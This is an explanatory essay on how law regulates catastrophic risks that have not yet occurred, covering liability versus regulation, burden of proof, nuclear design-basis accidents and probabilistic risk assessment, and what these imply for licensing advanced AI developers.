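# Regulation and liability for catastrophes that have not happened: nuclear power, other hazardous industries and advanced AI

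## How the law can act before a disaster

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large that the party causing it could not pay for it. Nuclear power plants and large chemical works carry such risks. Governments regulate them largely to prevent accidents that have never happened at the plant in question, or in some cases anywhere, so the rules are based more on calculation than on past losses. Some researchers now want to regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models in the same way.

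In a typical dispute, a regulator orders the owner of a working reactor to fit a second emergency cooling pump, in case a large pipe breaks and the first pump fails at the same moment. The pump is expensive, and no plant of that design has ever had such an accident. The owner points to decades of clean operation and asks for proof that the pump is worth its cost. The regulator has an engineering model and some test data on pipes and pumps, and does not want to wait for an accident to provide the proof. Whether its evidence is enough depends a good deal on the legal question in dispute and on which side has the burden of proof.

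The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses and inspects civil reactors in the United States. It took over that work in 1975 from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

### Expected loss and uncertainty

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the hot radioactive fuel in a reactor core. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way, but an NRC explainer uses it for the outcome the regulator wants to prevent, which is damage to the fuel. The probability is the chance that the harm occurs within a stated time, usually a year. The consequence is how bad the harm would be.

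For a long time, American nuclear regulators largely ignored probability. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, the agency traditionally asked what could go wrong and what the consequences would be, and only later asked how likely it was. The older approach produced the design-basis accident, a hypothetical accident that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public.

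Multiplying the probability by the loss gives the expected loss, which is the average loss per year over a very long run of years or a very large number of identical plants. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* gives this product as the traditional definition of risk. Suppose that a severe accident at the plant with the disputed pump has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year and would cost $50 billion. Then

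expected loss = 1/100,000 × $50 billion = $500,000 a year.

If the second pump would halve the probability of an accident, it would save society an average of $250,000 a year. If it costs $1 million a year to buy and maintain, the owner has a good case against it. But the 1 in 100,000 probability is a model's estimate. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 million a year, the pump saves $2.5 million, and the regulator has the better case. Several decades without an accident at this plant would be unsurprising under either probability.

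The doubt about which figure is right is uncertainty, which differs from probability. A gambler with a fair die knows the exact probability of a six but not what the next throw will be. The owner and the regulator are like a gambler who does not know what sort of die he has. Touzet and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty, meaning incomplete knowledge of the system itself. The NRC's project page covers it by adding a fourth question to the usual three about risk: how confident are the analysts in their answers?

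Expected loss also does not reflect whether the owner can pay for the damage or learn from experience how often it happens. A small fire with a probability of 1 in 10 a year and a cost of $5 million has the same expected loss as the severe accident, $500,000 a year. The owner can pay for the fire, and after twenty or thirty years will have a fair idea of how often fires break out, but cannot pay for the severe accident or learn its frequency in that time.

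### Four legal tools

A licence condition applies before a dangerous activity starts, or before it is allowed to continue. A reactor's owner needs permission to run it, and the permission comes with terms, such as fitting a second pump and testing it every three months. A prohibition also acts in advance, but it bans the activity however carefully it is done. Proposals to ban the development of the most advanced AI are an example.

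A penalty for breaching a duty applies later, once the plant is running. If the owner lets a pump rust, for example, the regulator can fine the owner or suspend the licence even though no pipe has broken. Damages come last, after a pipe has broken, radioactive material has spread over a neighbour's land and the neighbour has sued. In some fields, including nuclear power, the law imposes strict liability, so the neighbour need not prove that the owner was careless.

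The economist Steven Shavell has worked out much of the theory of when to use each kind of legal rule. His *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) sorts rules by whether they constrain behaviour directly, as licence conditions and prohibitions do, or through the threat of sanctions such as penalties and damages. It also sorts them by whether private parties or public authorities invoke them. A suit for damages, for example, needs a private person to bring it.

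The threat of liability can reduce risk before an accident, because an owner who expects to pay for any damage has a reason to buy the pump today. If the threat worked perfectly, there would be little need for a regulator, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose the owner in the same example has total assets of $2 billion. It can't lose more than that, however large the damage, so its expected loss is $20,000 a year. Halving the probability of an accident is therefore worth only $10,000 a year to the owner, compared with $250,000 a year to society.

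*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) uses four factors to choose between liability and regulation. Two favour regulation: the injurer's inability to pay, and the chance that the injurer will never be sued because victims cannot tell who harmed them or find out too late. The other two, knowledge and administrative cost, often favour liability, because the owner usually knows its plant better than any official does and there are no lawsuits to pay for in the many years when nothing goes wrong. Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

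*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) shows that a regulator with imperfect information will set some precautions wrongly, that liability deters less when those responsible might be insolvent or escape suit, and that society generally does best to use both regulation and liability. These results come from simplified models and do not measure the benefit of combining them in any real industry. They fit the usual treatment of reactors, which combines licensing and inspection with a liability law.

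One of Shavell's later arguments fits nuclear power less well. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* argues that negligence law, which makes careless people pay for the harm they cause, is cheaper to enforce because courts examine a defendant's care only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors must check everyone all the time. That saves money in the case of car crashes, but a court would examine a reactor operator's care only after the accident that everybody wanted to avoid.

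### Three questions of proof

People who argue about accidents that have been modelled but have not happened often demand "proof" without saying what they want proved. They might mean at least three things.

A regulator needs evidence to justify making a rule. For example, a regulator that wants to require a second pump in every plant of a certain design relies on test data, models and expert judgment about what might happen. If the owners challenge the rule, a court will expect the regulator to support it with reasons and evidence. The regulator does not have to show that an accident will happen, and could not, because the rule is meant to prevent it.

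Enforcement usually raises a much simpler issue. The regulator must show that the rule applied to this owner and that the owner broke it. The only evidence may be an inspector's report that the pump failed its test. The regulator doesn't have to prove how likely a pipe was to break, because it dealt with that question when it made the rule. Shavell notes in his paper on enforcement costs that authorities ordinarily assess compliance with regulation whether or not any harm has occurred.

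After an accident, a victim who wants compensation must prove an injury and its cause and, unless strict liability applies, the owner's carelessness. The victim doesn't need a forecast, because the accident has already happened. Cause can be the hardest part to prove. For example, a cancer that appears twenty years after a release of radiation generally looks like any other cancer.

The same argument can therefore be decisive in one setting and worthless in another. A company can defeat an ordinary claim for damages by showing that nobody has been hurt, but that does not excuse it from a fine for a rusty pump. Objecting that a risk model is speculative carries weight when a rule is being made, but little when an owner has ignored a valid rule for years. Similarly, good evidence that an industry is dangerous may justify a new duty without showing that any particular company has broken an existing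 one, let alone that it owes anyone money.

### Burden and standard of proof

The side that bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. In most civil cases the claim must be more likely true than false, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

When the facts are obscure, as they nearly always are for an accident that has never happened, a decision can depend heavily on who must prove their case and to what standard. Suppose a tribunal thinks it 40% likely that the emergency pumps would work as designed. If the applicant for a licence must prove that they would, the applicant loses. If an objector must prove that they would not, the 60% chance that the objector is right is enough when the standard is more than 50%, but not when it is, say, 75%.

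The standard of proof applies to the claim being made, which may itself be about a probability. A regulator who has to show that an accident has a chance of at least 1 in 10,000 a year must persuade the tribunal that this estimate is more likely right than wrong. It need not show that the accident is more likely than not to happen, since no sane government would allow a reactor that dangerous to start. Someone who objects that a disaster is "unproven" can start by disputing the estimate and end up, without anyone noticing, demanding proof that the accident will probably happen.

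Normally people may do what the law does not forbid, and a government that wants to stop them must say why. Under a licensing law, an activity is unlawful until the regulator permits it, and the applicant must make the case for permission. The NRC's *Burden of proof* rule states that "the applicant or the proponent of an order has the burden of proof" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. A companion provision for hearings on spent fuel storage, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Burden of proof* (2010), describes the applicant's burden as the "risk of non-persuasion". It also requires anyone who asks for a full adjudicatory hearing to show first that one should take place, so objectors also have something to prove.

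The owner with the disputed pump already has its licence. If NRC staff now seek an order against that one plant, they are the "proponent of an order" and bear the burden of proof. Doubt about the pipe and the model, which counted against the owner before the licence was granted, now counts in its favour, even if the pipe, the model and the doubt are all unchanged since the owner first applied.

### Why the AI debate borrows from nuclear power

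Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many writers make the comparison because they see nuclear technology as the most relevant precedent for a danger on a global scale. Much of this literature concerns bombs, arms races and treaties. A smaller and fairly recent group of works looks at domestic safety regulation and treats the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints. One proposal in that group is "affirmative safety", which would require AI developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits fixed in advance.

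*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes a licensing system modelled on nuclear, aviation and drug regulation, in which a developer would have to make a safety case before development begins. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Both requirements would shift the burden of proof to the developer, as a reactor licence shifts it to the applicant.

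In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. They also doubt that existing liability law suits AI, partly because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice when developers, application builders and users all contributed to it. In Shavell's terms, this difficulty makes the injurer more likely to escape suit, which is a reason to regulate beforehand.

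The main limit of the analogy is that engineers understand reactor physics far better than anyone understands AI models. An engineer can calculate how fast fuel heats up when the cooling water drains away, and can test a pipe until it bursts. An AI model has no comparable set of parts. Its developers use an automatic procedure to fit billions or trillions of numerical values to data, and Touzet and colleagues observe that this leaves them without a full blueprint of the system's internal logic. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) compares the analyst's task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Jackson, Raman and colleagues add in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the classical nuclear method assumes analysts can identify in advance how a system might fail, which they think is a poor fit for AI systems in open-ended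 settings.

The contrast is only partial. Reactors have human operators, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania involved a series of equipment failures and human errors of a kind that, as Touzet and colleagues note, older methods of analysis had struggled to predict. Hatz also argues that comparing two fields can be instructive precisely where they differ. But the difference matters a great deal for the burden of proof, which an applicant for a reactor licence can meet because accepted methods exist for doing so. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes the idea of safety cases seriously but concedes that no one yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of advanced future systems. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that computer scientists still could not give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

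Because so little is known about the risk, a regulator who had to establish the probability of an AI catastrophe would probably fail, and so would a developer who had to prove safety to the standard required of a nuclear reactor. A law that demanded such proof from developers would in effect be a ban.

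## The accident a plant must be built to survive

The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem with reactors in the 1950s. Companies wanted to build large nuclear plants, but no such plant had run long enough to have an accident record. In 1957 the Commission published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, usually called WASH-740. The Brookhaven scientists imagined a reactor about 30 miles from a large city that released half of its fission products, the radioactive remains of split uranium atoms, in unfavourable weather. In their worst case, the release killed 3,400 people, injured 43,000 and caused $7 billion in property damage.

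The study gave no usable probability to go with these figures. The specialists consulted thought such an accident very unlikely, but those who estimated the probability gave anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year for each reactor. With a loss of $7 billion, the expected loss is somewhere between $70,000 and $7 a year. That range is too wide to help anyone decide how many pumps a reactor needs. The study did help to persuade Congress to pass a nuclear liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, later in 1957.

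Because regulators lacked a probability for such an accident, they told the applicant to assume a particular one and show by calculation that the plant could cope with it. They first called the assumed accident the "maximum credible accident" and later the "design-basis accident". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* allows engineers to take design values from accepted good practice or from an analysis of a postulated accident's effects.

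### The broken pipe

The main design-basis accident for a water-cooled reactor starts with a break in the largest pipe in the cooling system. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, this pipe is about 30 inches across and carries water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The applicant must assume that the pipe breaks completely and the two ends move apart, so that water pours out of both. Engineers call this a double-ended guillotine break.

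The chain reaction stops almost at once because it cannot continue without the water. But the fission products in the fuel keep producing heat, at first about 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power. In a large reactor that is about 200 megawatts, with very little water left to carry it away. Pressurised tanks automatically empty into the reactor, and pumps must then refill it and keep it full. The applicant must also assume that the outside electricity supply has failed, so the pumps depend on the plant's own diesel generators.

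Next, the applicant must find the one component of the emergency cooling system whose failure would do the most damage, and assume that it fails too. This single-failure rule explains the order for a second pump in the dispute described earlier. If the plant has only one pump, the applicant must assume that pump fails, and the calculation ends with a melted core. The rule takes the place of reliability figures, so an engineer can decide to install a second pump without knowing whether a pump fails once in 100 starts or once in 10,000.

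Section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations sets five limits on the result. Most of them protect the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the uranium fuel pellets. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which produces more heat, releases hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. No part of the cladding may therefore get hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C), and the reaction may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness anywhere. The hydrogen may not exceed 1% of what would be produced if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the plant must be able to keep cooling it for as long as it stays hot.

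The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 2026 proposed rule, explains why the Atomic Energy Commission chose these limits in 1973. The commissioners wanted the pellets to stay in their separate rods, "in an easily coolable array". They feared that the tubes might swell and block the water channels, or that the pellets might fall into a heap. They thought that any core within the temperature and oxidation limits would have a coolable shape, but they kept the shape requirement because the other limits were meant to achieve it.

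Almost any plant would pass with an optimistic enough model, so a companion text, Appendix K, prescribes much of the calculation. For example, engineers must assume the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and add 20% to a standard estimate of the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown. Since 1988 owners have been allowed to use more realistic models if they work out the uncertainty in the result and allow for it.

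### The 25 rem reference dose

Even after showing that the emergency cooling works, an applicant must assume, in a separate calculation, that the core has suffered major damage. This is an example of defence in depth, the practice of putting several barriers between the fuel and the public and designing each as if the one before it might fail. The fuel's cladding is one barrier, the cooling system's pipes and vessel are another, and a thick containment building surrounds both. Distance from towns and evacuation plans are the last protections.

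In this second calculation, a large amount of radioactive material escapes from the fuel into the containment building, which leaks at the highest rate its licence allows. One of the systems that clean the air inside has failed, and the weather is unfavourable. An imaginary person stands at the edge of the site, directly downwind, for two hours and takes no precautions. The design passes if the person's dose is at most 25 rem.

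The rem is a unit of radiation dose that allows for biological harm. An average American gets about 0.31 rem a year from natural sources, so 25 rem in two hours equals about 80 years of natural exposure. That dose is well below the level at which radiation sickness begins, but it still raises the risk of cancer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a risk figure for workers of 4 fatal cancers for every 10,000 people exposed to 1 rem. At that rate, 25 rem would add about 1 percentage point to a person's chance of dying of cancer.

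The NRC uses 25 rem as a reference value for judging whether a plant's safety features and site are good enough, and does not regard it as an acceptable dose for the plant's neighbours. Since every assumption in the calculation is pessimistic, a plant that scores just under 25 rem should expose people to far less in a real accident. The agency's evidence is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which badly damaged the core and gave the most exposed member of the public an estimated 0.1 rem. That is encouraging, but it comes from a single accident in which the containment building held.

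### The hearings of 1972–73

The limits on cladding came from a long public dispute over whether anyone could predict what emergency cooling water would do. Around the end of 1970, engineers at the Atomic Energy Commission's test station in Idaho simulated a pipe break in a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. Much of the emergency water never reached the model core because steam carried it around the side of the vessel and out through the break.

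The Commission responded in June 1971 with interim limits, including a maximum cladding temperature of 2,300°F, and kept licensing reactors. Local opponents of several plants objected, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Commission opened a hearing in January 1972 that ran into 1973 and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript.

Both sides agreed that nobody had ever tested a full-sized reactor by breaking its main pipe. The manufacturers argued that the Idaho model was too small and too unlike a real reactor to prove much, and that their calculations used assumptions so cautious that the gaps in knowledge did not matter. The critics replied that nobody can tell whether an assumption is cautious without knowing how the real system behaves. Some of the Commission's own laboratory scientists said under questioning that they shared these doubts, which considerably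 damaged the agency's reputation.

At the end of 1973 the Commission lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and issued the calculation rules of Appendix K. It kept licensing reactors without waiting for a large test, in effect treating the uncertainty as a reason for a wider margin.

The large test came later, at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, a working reactor that engineers had built to simulate pipe breaks. It produced 50 megawatts of heat, perhaps a sixtieth of the output of a big commercial plant. Engineers ran its first large-break test with a nuclear core in December 1978, when dozens of commercial reactors were already running. The emergency water reached the core, and the cladding stayed far below the 2,200°F limit and cooler than the licensing models would have predicted. Later tests in the series gave similar results. The manufacturers therefore seem to have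 been right that the calculations were pessimistic, at least for the sort of fuel and accident that LOFT could reproduce with a core only about half as tall as a commercial one.

LOFT left some questions open because the fuel has changed since 1973. Owners now leave fuel in the reactor longer to get more energy out of each tonne. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes experiments from the early 1980s in which used fuel crumbled during a simulated loss of coolant and slid down into the swollen part of the tube. The agency gave the problem a low priority and dropped it in 1995 because it judged that the pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K more than covered it. In 2006, researchers at the Halden reactor in Norway tested a piece of very heavily used fuel. The tube split, and a large amount of the fuel came out. More than 40% of the fuel had turned almost to powder.

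The Halden sample had been used much more than the NRC allows in commercial reactors, and in 2015 the agency's staff saw no immediate danger. But in 1973 the commissioners had expected the fuel to stay inside a burst tube, and had no reason then to think otherwise. Separate research, begun in 1997, found that the existing limits may not always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. NRC staff sent the commissioners a revised rule in 2016, and the commissioners sent it back for more work in 2024. In the meantime, the staff have checked each year that the plants remain safe.

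### Judgement in place of probability

A stipulated accident greatly simplifies the regulator's task. The regulator has to judge that a broken pipe is credible enough to plan for, but does not have to say whether it will happen once in ten thousand years or once in ten million. The regulator then checks whether a calculated temperature is above or below 2,200°F, and the owner cannot object that the pipe probably won't break.

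An owner can be in breach of the law even if nothing has gone wrong at the plant. Suppose an engineer finds a mistake in the cooling calculation, and the corrected figure is 2,230°F, which is above the limit. The reactor is running exactly as it did the day before, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regards operation beyond the limits as an immediate safety concern, and the owner must act promptly to bring the plant back within them.

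The method can also protect against accidents that nobody listed. A cooling system that can refill a reactor after the worst possible pipe break should handle many smaller leaks, and a strong containment building is useful whatever damaged the core.

The weakness of this method is that someone has to choose which accidents a plant must survive. A pump and its spare can fail together, and a pipe can break during an earthquake that has also knocked out the diesel generators, but designers cannot plan for every such combination. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Beyond design-basis accidents* defines the accidents outside the design basis as sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they were "judged to be too unlikely". So the method, which seemed to do without probability, still relies on it to decide which accidents to leave out.

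The judgement proved wrong at Three Mile Island. The large pipes stayed intact, but the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system had too much water and turned the flow down. About half the core melted. The official scenario concentrated on one huge break and one failed component, but the real accident was a small leak made much worse by several other failures and the operators' mistakes. The containment building, which designers had sized for the huge break, still kept nearly all the radioactive material in.

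The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 showed the limits of the single-failure rule. The plant's designers planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres. The owner later raised that figure to about 6 metres, but the wave was more than twice that height. It flooded most of the emergency generators and much of the electrical switchgear at the same time, so the spares were no help and three reactor cores melted.

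The NRC set up a task force of senior staff, which reported that July. The task force judged a similar sequence of events unlikely in the United States and thought American plants could safely keep operating. But it called the agency's rules on accidents beyond the design basis a "patchwork". One rule covered a complete loss of alternating-current power, which is essentially what happened at Fukushima. It required American plants to withstand such a loss, but typically for only four or eight hours, while the one at Fukushima lasted for days.

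The task force also wanted every plant to recalculate its earthquake and flood hazards, and in 2012 the NRC told all operating plants to do so. According to the NRC, the earthquake hazards at some sites were noticeably different from those in earlier assessments. The estimates changed because experts had better data and methods, not because the ground had changed. At some sites, the old judgment about which earthquakes were credible was no longer right.

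### The worst case at a chemical plant

Owners of American chemical plants must also consider a severe accident, but the results have much less legal effect. Under Part 68 of the Environmental Protection Agency's regulations, anyone who keeps more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances must analyse a worst-case release. For a toxic gas, the owner must usually assume that the entire contents of the largest vessel escape within ten minutes, in light wind and stable air, so that the cloud disperses slowly. The owner may count on a passive barrier, such as an enclosure around the vessel, if it would survive the accident, but not on alarms, sprays or quick action by staff.

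A waterworks that keeps several one-ton cylinders of chlorine must assume that one of them empties at 200 pounds a minute. It must then work out how far the gas would travel before its concentration fell below a set toxic level, and estimate how many people live within that distance. As in the nuclear rules, nobody has to estimate how likely such a release is.

A reactor whose calculated temperature is too high can't lawfully run in that condition. Part 68 sets no maximum for the number of people inside the circle, so the waterworks can operate even if its circle takes in 50,000. The result does affect the owner's other duties, which are lighter if the worst case reaches no members of the public and the site has had no serious accident in the past five years. Other owners must also analyse a more likely release, maintain a programme to prevent accidents and coordinate with the local emergency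 services.

This difference matters when applying the idea of a worst-case scenario to AI. Governments already require thousands of ordinary businesses to describe the worst thing their products might do, which is a fairly modest demand. It would be much harder for an AI company to show that the public would come through the worst case unharmed, without the accepted methods that reactor engineers have.

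### The proposal of 2026 to draw the line by numbers

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" that would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The agency responded with its 2026 proposed rule and allowed 45 days for public comment.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concedes that its main list of definitions has never included a definition of "design basis event" or a method for choosing one, although the meaning of "safety-related" equipment depends on the term. Staff and applicants have instead used the list of accidents in the agency's review manual. That list works well for large water-cooled reactors but can be a poor guide to new designs, particularly those not cooled by water.

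The proposal would define both design-basis and beyond-design-basis events. A separate draft guide, DG-1454, would give the numerical thresholds, which would depend mainly on how often the event that starts an accident is likely to occur. Applicants could argue for a different approach without a formal exemption. Analysis of rarer events would be less cautious, and owners would not always need safety-grade equipment to deal with them. The definitions would bind applicants for new licences from 180 days after a final rule took effect, but adoption would be optional for existing plants.

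Existing rules on specific rare events, such as the complete loss of alternating-current power, would stay. But the agency accepts that some events not named in any regulation could be dismissed as "non-credible" and no longer considered at all.

Sorting accidents by their first event spares applicants the full probabilistic risk assessment they would typically need to work out the frequency of a whole sequence of failures. The NRC did not want to add that burden. But the frequency of the first event may be a poor guide to how the accident will end. At Three Mile Island the first event was an interruption in the water supply to the steam generators, a fault any plant operator would expect to see from time to time. Later failures and mistakes turned it into a disaster.

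The proposal would also change the rules on accidents involving control rods, which absorb neutrons and so limit the chain reaction. Applicants must currently analyse what would happen if a rod shot or dropped out of the core and the power suddenly surged. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would no longer require those two analyses, and applicants could propose and justify a different accident that suits their design. They would still have to show that the plant can survive a sudden surge in power.

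The proposal would also let plants treat breaks above a certain size, including the guillotine break, as beyond the design basis. They would still have to show that they could cope with the guillotine break, but they could use realistic assumptions, count on ordinary equipment, and leave out both the single failure and the loss of outside power. A plant's owner would then have a much better case against the second pump, at least if the guillotine break was the only reason for it.

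To find the dividing size, the agency began with breaks that experts expected about once in 100,000 years of operation at one reactor, a threshold specific to the pipe-break proposal. For pressurised-water reactors, the corresponding hole was 6 to 10 inches across. To allow for uncertainty, the staff then raised the dividing size to the inside diameter of the largest pipe that joins the main cooling loop, typically 10 or 11 inches. The main loop's own pipes are much wider and thicker, so the junction looked like a sensible place to draw the line.

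"Data-backed" is slightly generous, because the line still depends on expert judgement. Only a few small pipes, less than 2 inches in diameter, have ruptured in the relevant systems, so there are no large breaks from which to calculate a frequency. The frequencies came mainly from estimates that a panel of experts gave in the 2000s, a technique that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes as suited to cases where data or models are insufficient. The agency has since checked the estimates against newer operating experience and computer models of cracking, and thinks they are, if anything, too high.

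A reasonable safety argument supports the change. A plant that must prepare for an enormous and very unlikely break may have to arrange its pumps and generators in ways that do not suit smaller, more likely breaks. The NRC expects that some plants would use the change to handle small breaks better. Others would use it to run at higher power, which could increase the overall risk.

A plant that gave up all protection against the largest break would always pass the agency's usual test for a "small" increase in risk, the agency notes, because the break is so rare. It therefore proposes a stricter test for these plants and would still require them to be able to survive the break.

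## Estimating the probability of an accident that has never happened

No commercial reactor has ever had a pipe in its main cooling loop break completely in two (a "guillotine break"), so nobody can estimate the frequency of such breaks from past cases. But pumps sometimes fail to start, valves stick and operators misread gauges, and plant owners keep records of these smaller problems. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the frequencies of these failures to estimate how often several of them would coincide and cause an accident.

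### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and works forwards. At each safety system, the tree splits into two branches, one where the system works and one where it fails. If the emergency pumps deliver water, the core stays cool. If they don't, the analyst next asks whether the containment building holds. The frequency of any route through the tree is the frequency of the initial fault multiplied by the probability of each branch along the way.

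A fault tree supplies those probabilities by working backwards from one failure to its possible causes. An analyst might start with "no water reaches the core". Either a blockage in a pipe that feeds both pumps or the failure of both pumps would cause that. The analyst then looks for the causes of each of these failures, and continues until reaching parts that have failed often enough to have a measured failure rate. As Jackson and colleagues note, a fault tree also shows which combinations of failures are critical, which is useful to engineers even when the probability estimates are poor.

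Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, each of which fails once in 100 demands (these numbers are invented). If the pumps fail independently, they fail together once in 10,000 demands (1/100 × 1/100).

They may not be independent. The same crew may have fitted the same wrong part to both, or a burst pipe may flood the room they share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, then

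shared causes: 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000

separate causes: (9/10 × 1/100)² ≈ 1/12,000.

Together these come to about once in 1,000 demands, roughly ten times as often as the first answer. Adding a third identical pump would barely help. If the pumps failed independently, all three would fail together once in a million demands, but the shared causes would still disable all three about once in 1,000. In the dispute over the second pump, the regulator might do better to ask for a different type of pump in a different room.

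If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the core loses its cooling about once in a million years. An analyst who wrongly treated the pumps as independent would estimate once in 10 million years. A real PRA adds up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences.

The inputs vary widely in quality. Owners test their pumps regularly, so an analyst may have thousands of test results to support the figure of 1 in 100. The share of failures with a common cause is much harder to estimate because such failures are rare and their causes are often unusual, like the tsunami that flooded the generators at Fukushima.

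### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission's early estimates of the probability of a major reactor accident varied widely. In the 1960s, one calculation implied that a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. Another put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion a year for each reactor. The Commission's staff thought the estimates were useless, and the Commission did not publish them.

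The Commission tried again in the 1970s, using fault trees. Stephen Hanauer, a senior adviser, was persuaded but uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he asked, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Saul Levine of the Commission's staff directed the study, which took three years and cost $3 million.

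The NRC published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. The study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), or about once every 200 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. Its executive summary compared reactor accidents with other disasters and suggested that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

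The team had analysed only two plants in detail. According to the NRC's own history of the study, limited data made the calculations uncertain, and the summary hid this uncertainty by presenting the very low probabilities with confidence. Critics attacked the study so fiercely that in 1977 the agency asked Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to lead an outside review.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated", and according to the NRC they called some calculations "indefensible". In January 1979 the agency withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But in the same statement, the NRC (1979) supported wider use of PRA in its decisions.

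The accident at Three Mile Island ten weeks later greatly improved the study's reputation. It combined a small leak, an interrupted water supply and operators' mistakes, which Rasmussen's team had found contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that dominated licensing. The official inquiries recommended that the NRC make more use of PRA.

The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers much better than its main estimate, which was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors had run for only a little over 400 reactor-years by then. At the estimated rate, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%.

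### Near misses

Lewis and his colleagues also wanted the NRC to learn more from faults that had not led to accidents. In 1979 the agency set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which uses risk models to work out how close such faults came to damaging a plant's core.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes the basic method. Suppose an inspector at an invented plant with two emergency pumps finds that one has been broken for six months. The analyst sets that pump's chance of working to zero and reruns the calculation. The cooling pipe had a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking during those six months, and the other pump fails once in 100 demands, so the chance of losing all cooling was 1 in 200,000. With both pumps in service, it would have been about 1 in 2 million.

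The risk depends heavily on why the pump broke. If it broke because of a bad part that the other pump may also contain, the other pump's chance of failing rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9, and the chance of losing all cooling in the six months rises to about 1 in 18,000.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if it carried at least a 1 in a million chance of core damage, and as a significant precursor if the chance was at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had corroded through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The agency later estimated that the plant's condition over the previous year had carried about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage.

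Precursors are far more common than meltdowns, so they give regulators much more to learn from. But the final probability estimate still comes from a model, and analysts can disagree widely about it. The programme's first report, on the years 1969 to 1979, implied that severe core damage would occur between once in 200 and once in 600 reactor-years. Industry reviewers thought this rate was far too high.

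### What an accident-free record can prove

If accidents happen at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of having none in n years is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 3.0/n, approximately.

If an accident has never happened, the 95% upper bound on its annual rate is roughly three divided by the number of years on record. At any higher rate, a record that long without an accident would occur less than 5% of the time.

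An owner who has run one reactor for 40 years without an accident can therefore rule out only rates above 3/40, or about 1 in 13 a year. To show from experience alone that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the owner would need 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. A fleet of 100 identical reactors would take 300 years to accumulate that much experience. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years.

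The sum assumes that the plants are alike and do not change, while real plants age, get new equipment and change their staff.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The rate estimated in the Reactor Safety Study implies about one meltdown in that time. There have been three major accidents with melted cores, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If that rate were correct, the chance of three or more would be about 8%, which is some evidence against the estimate but not enough to reject it.

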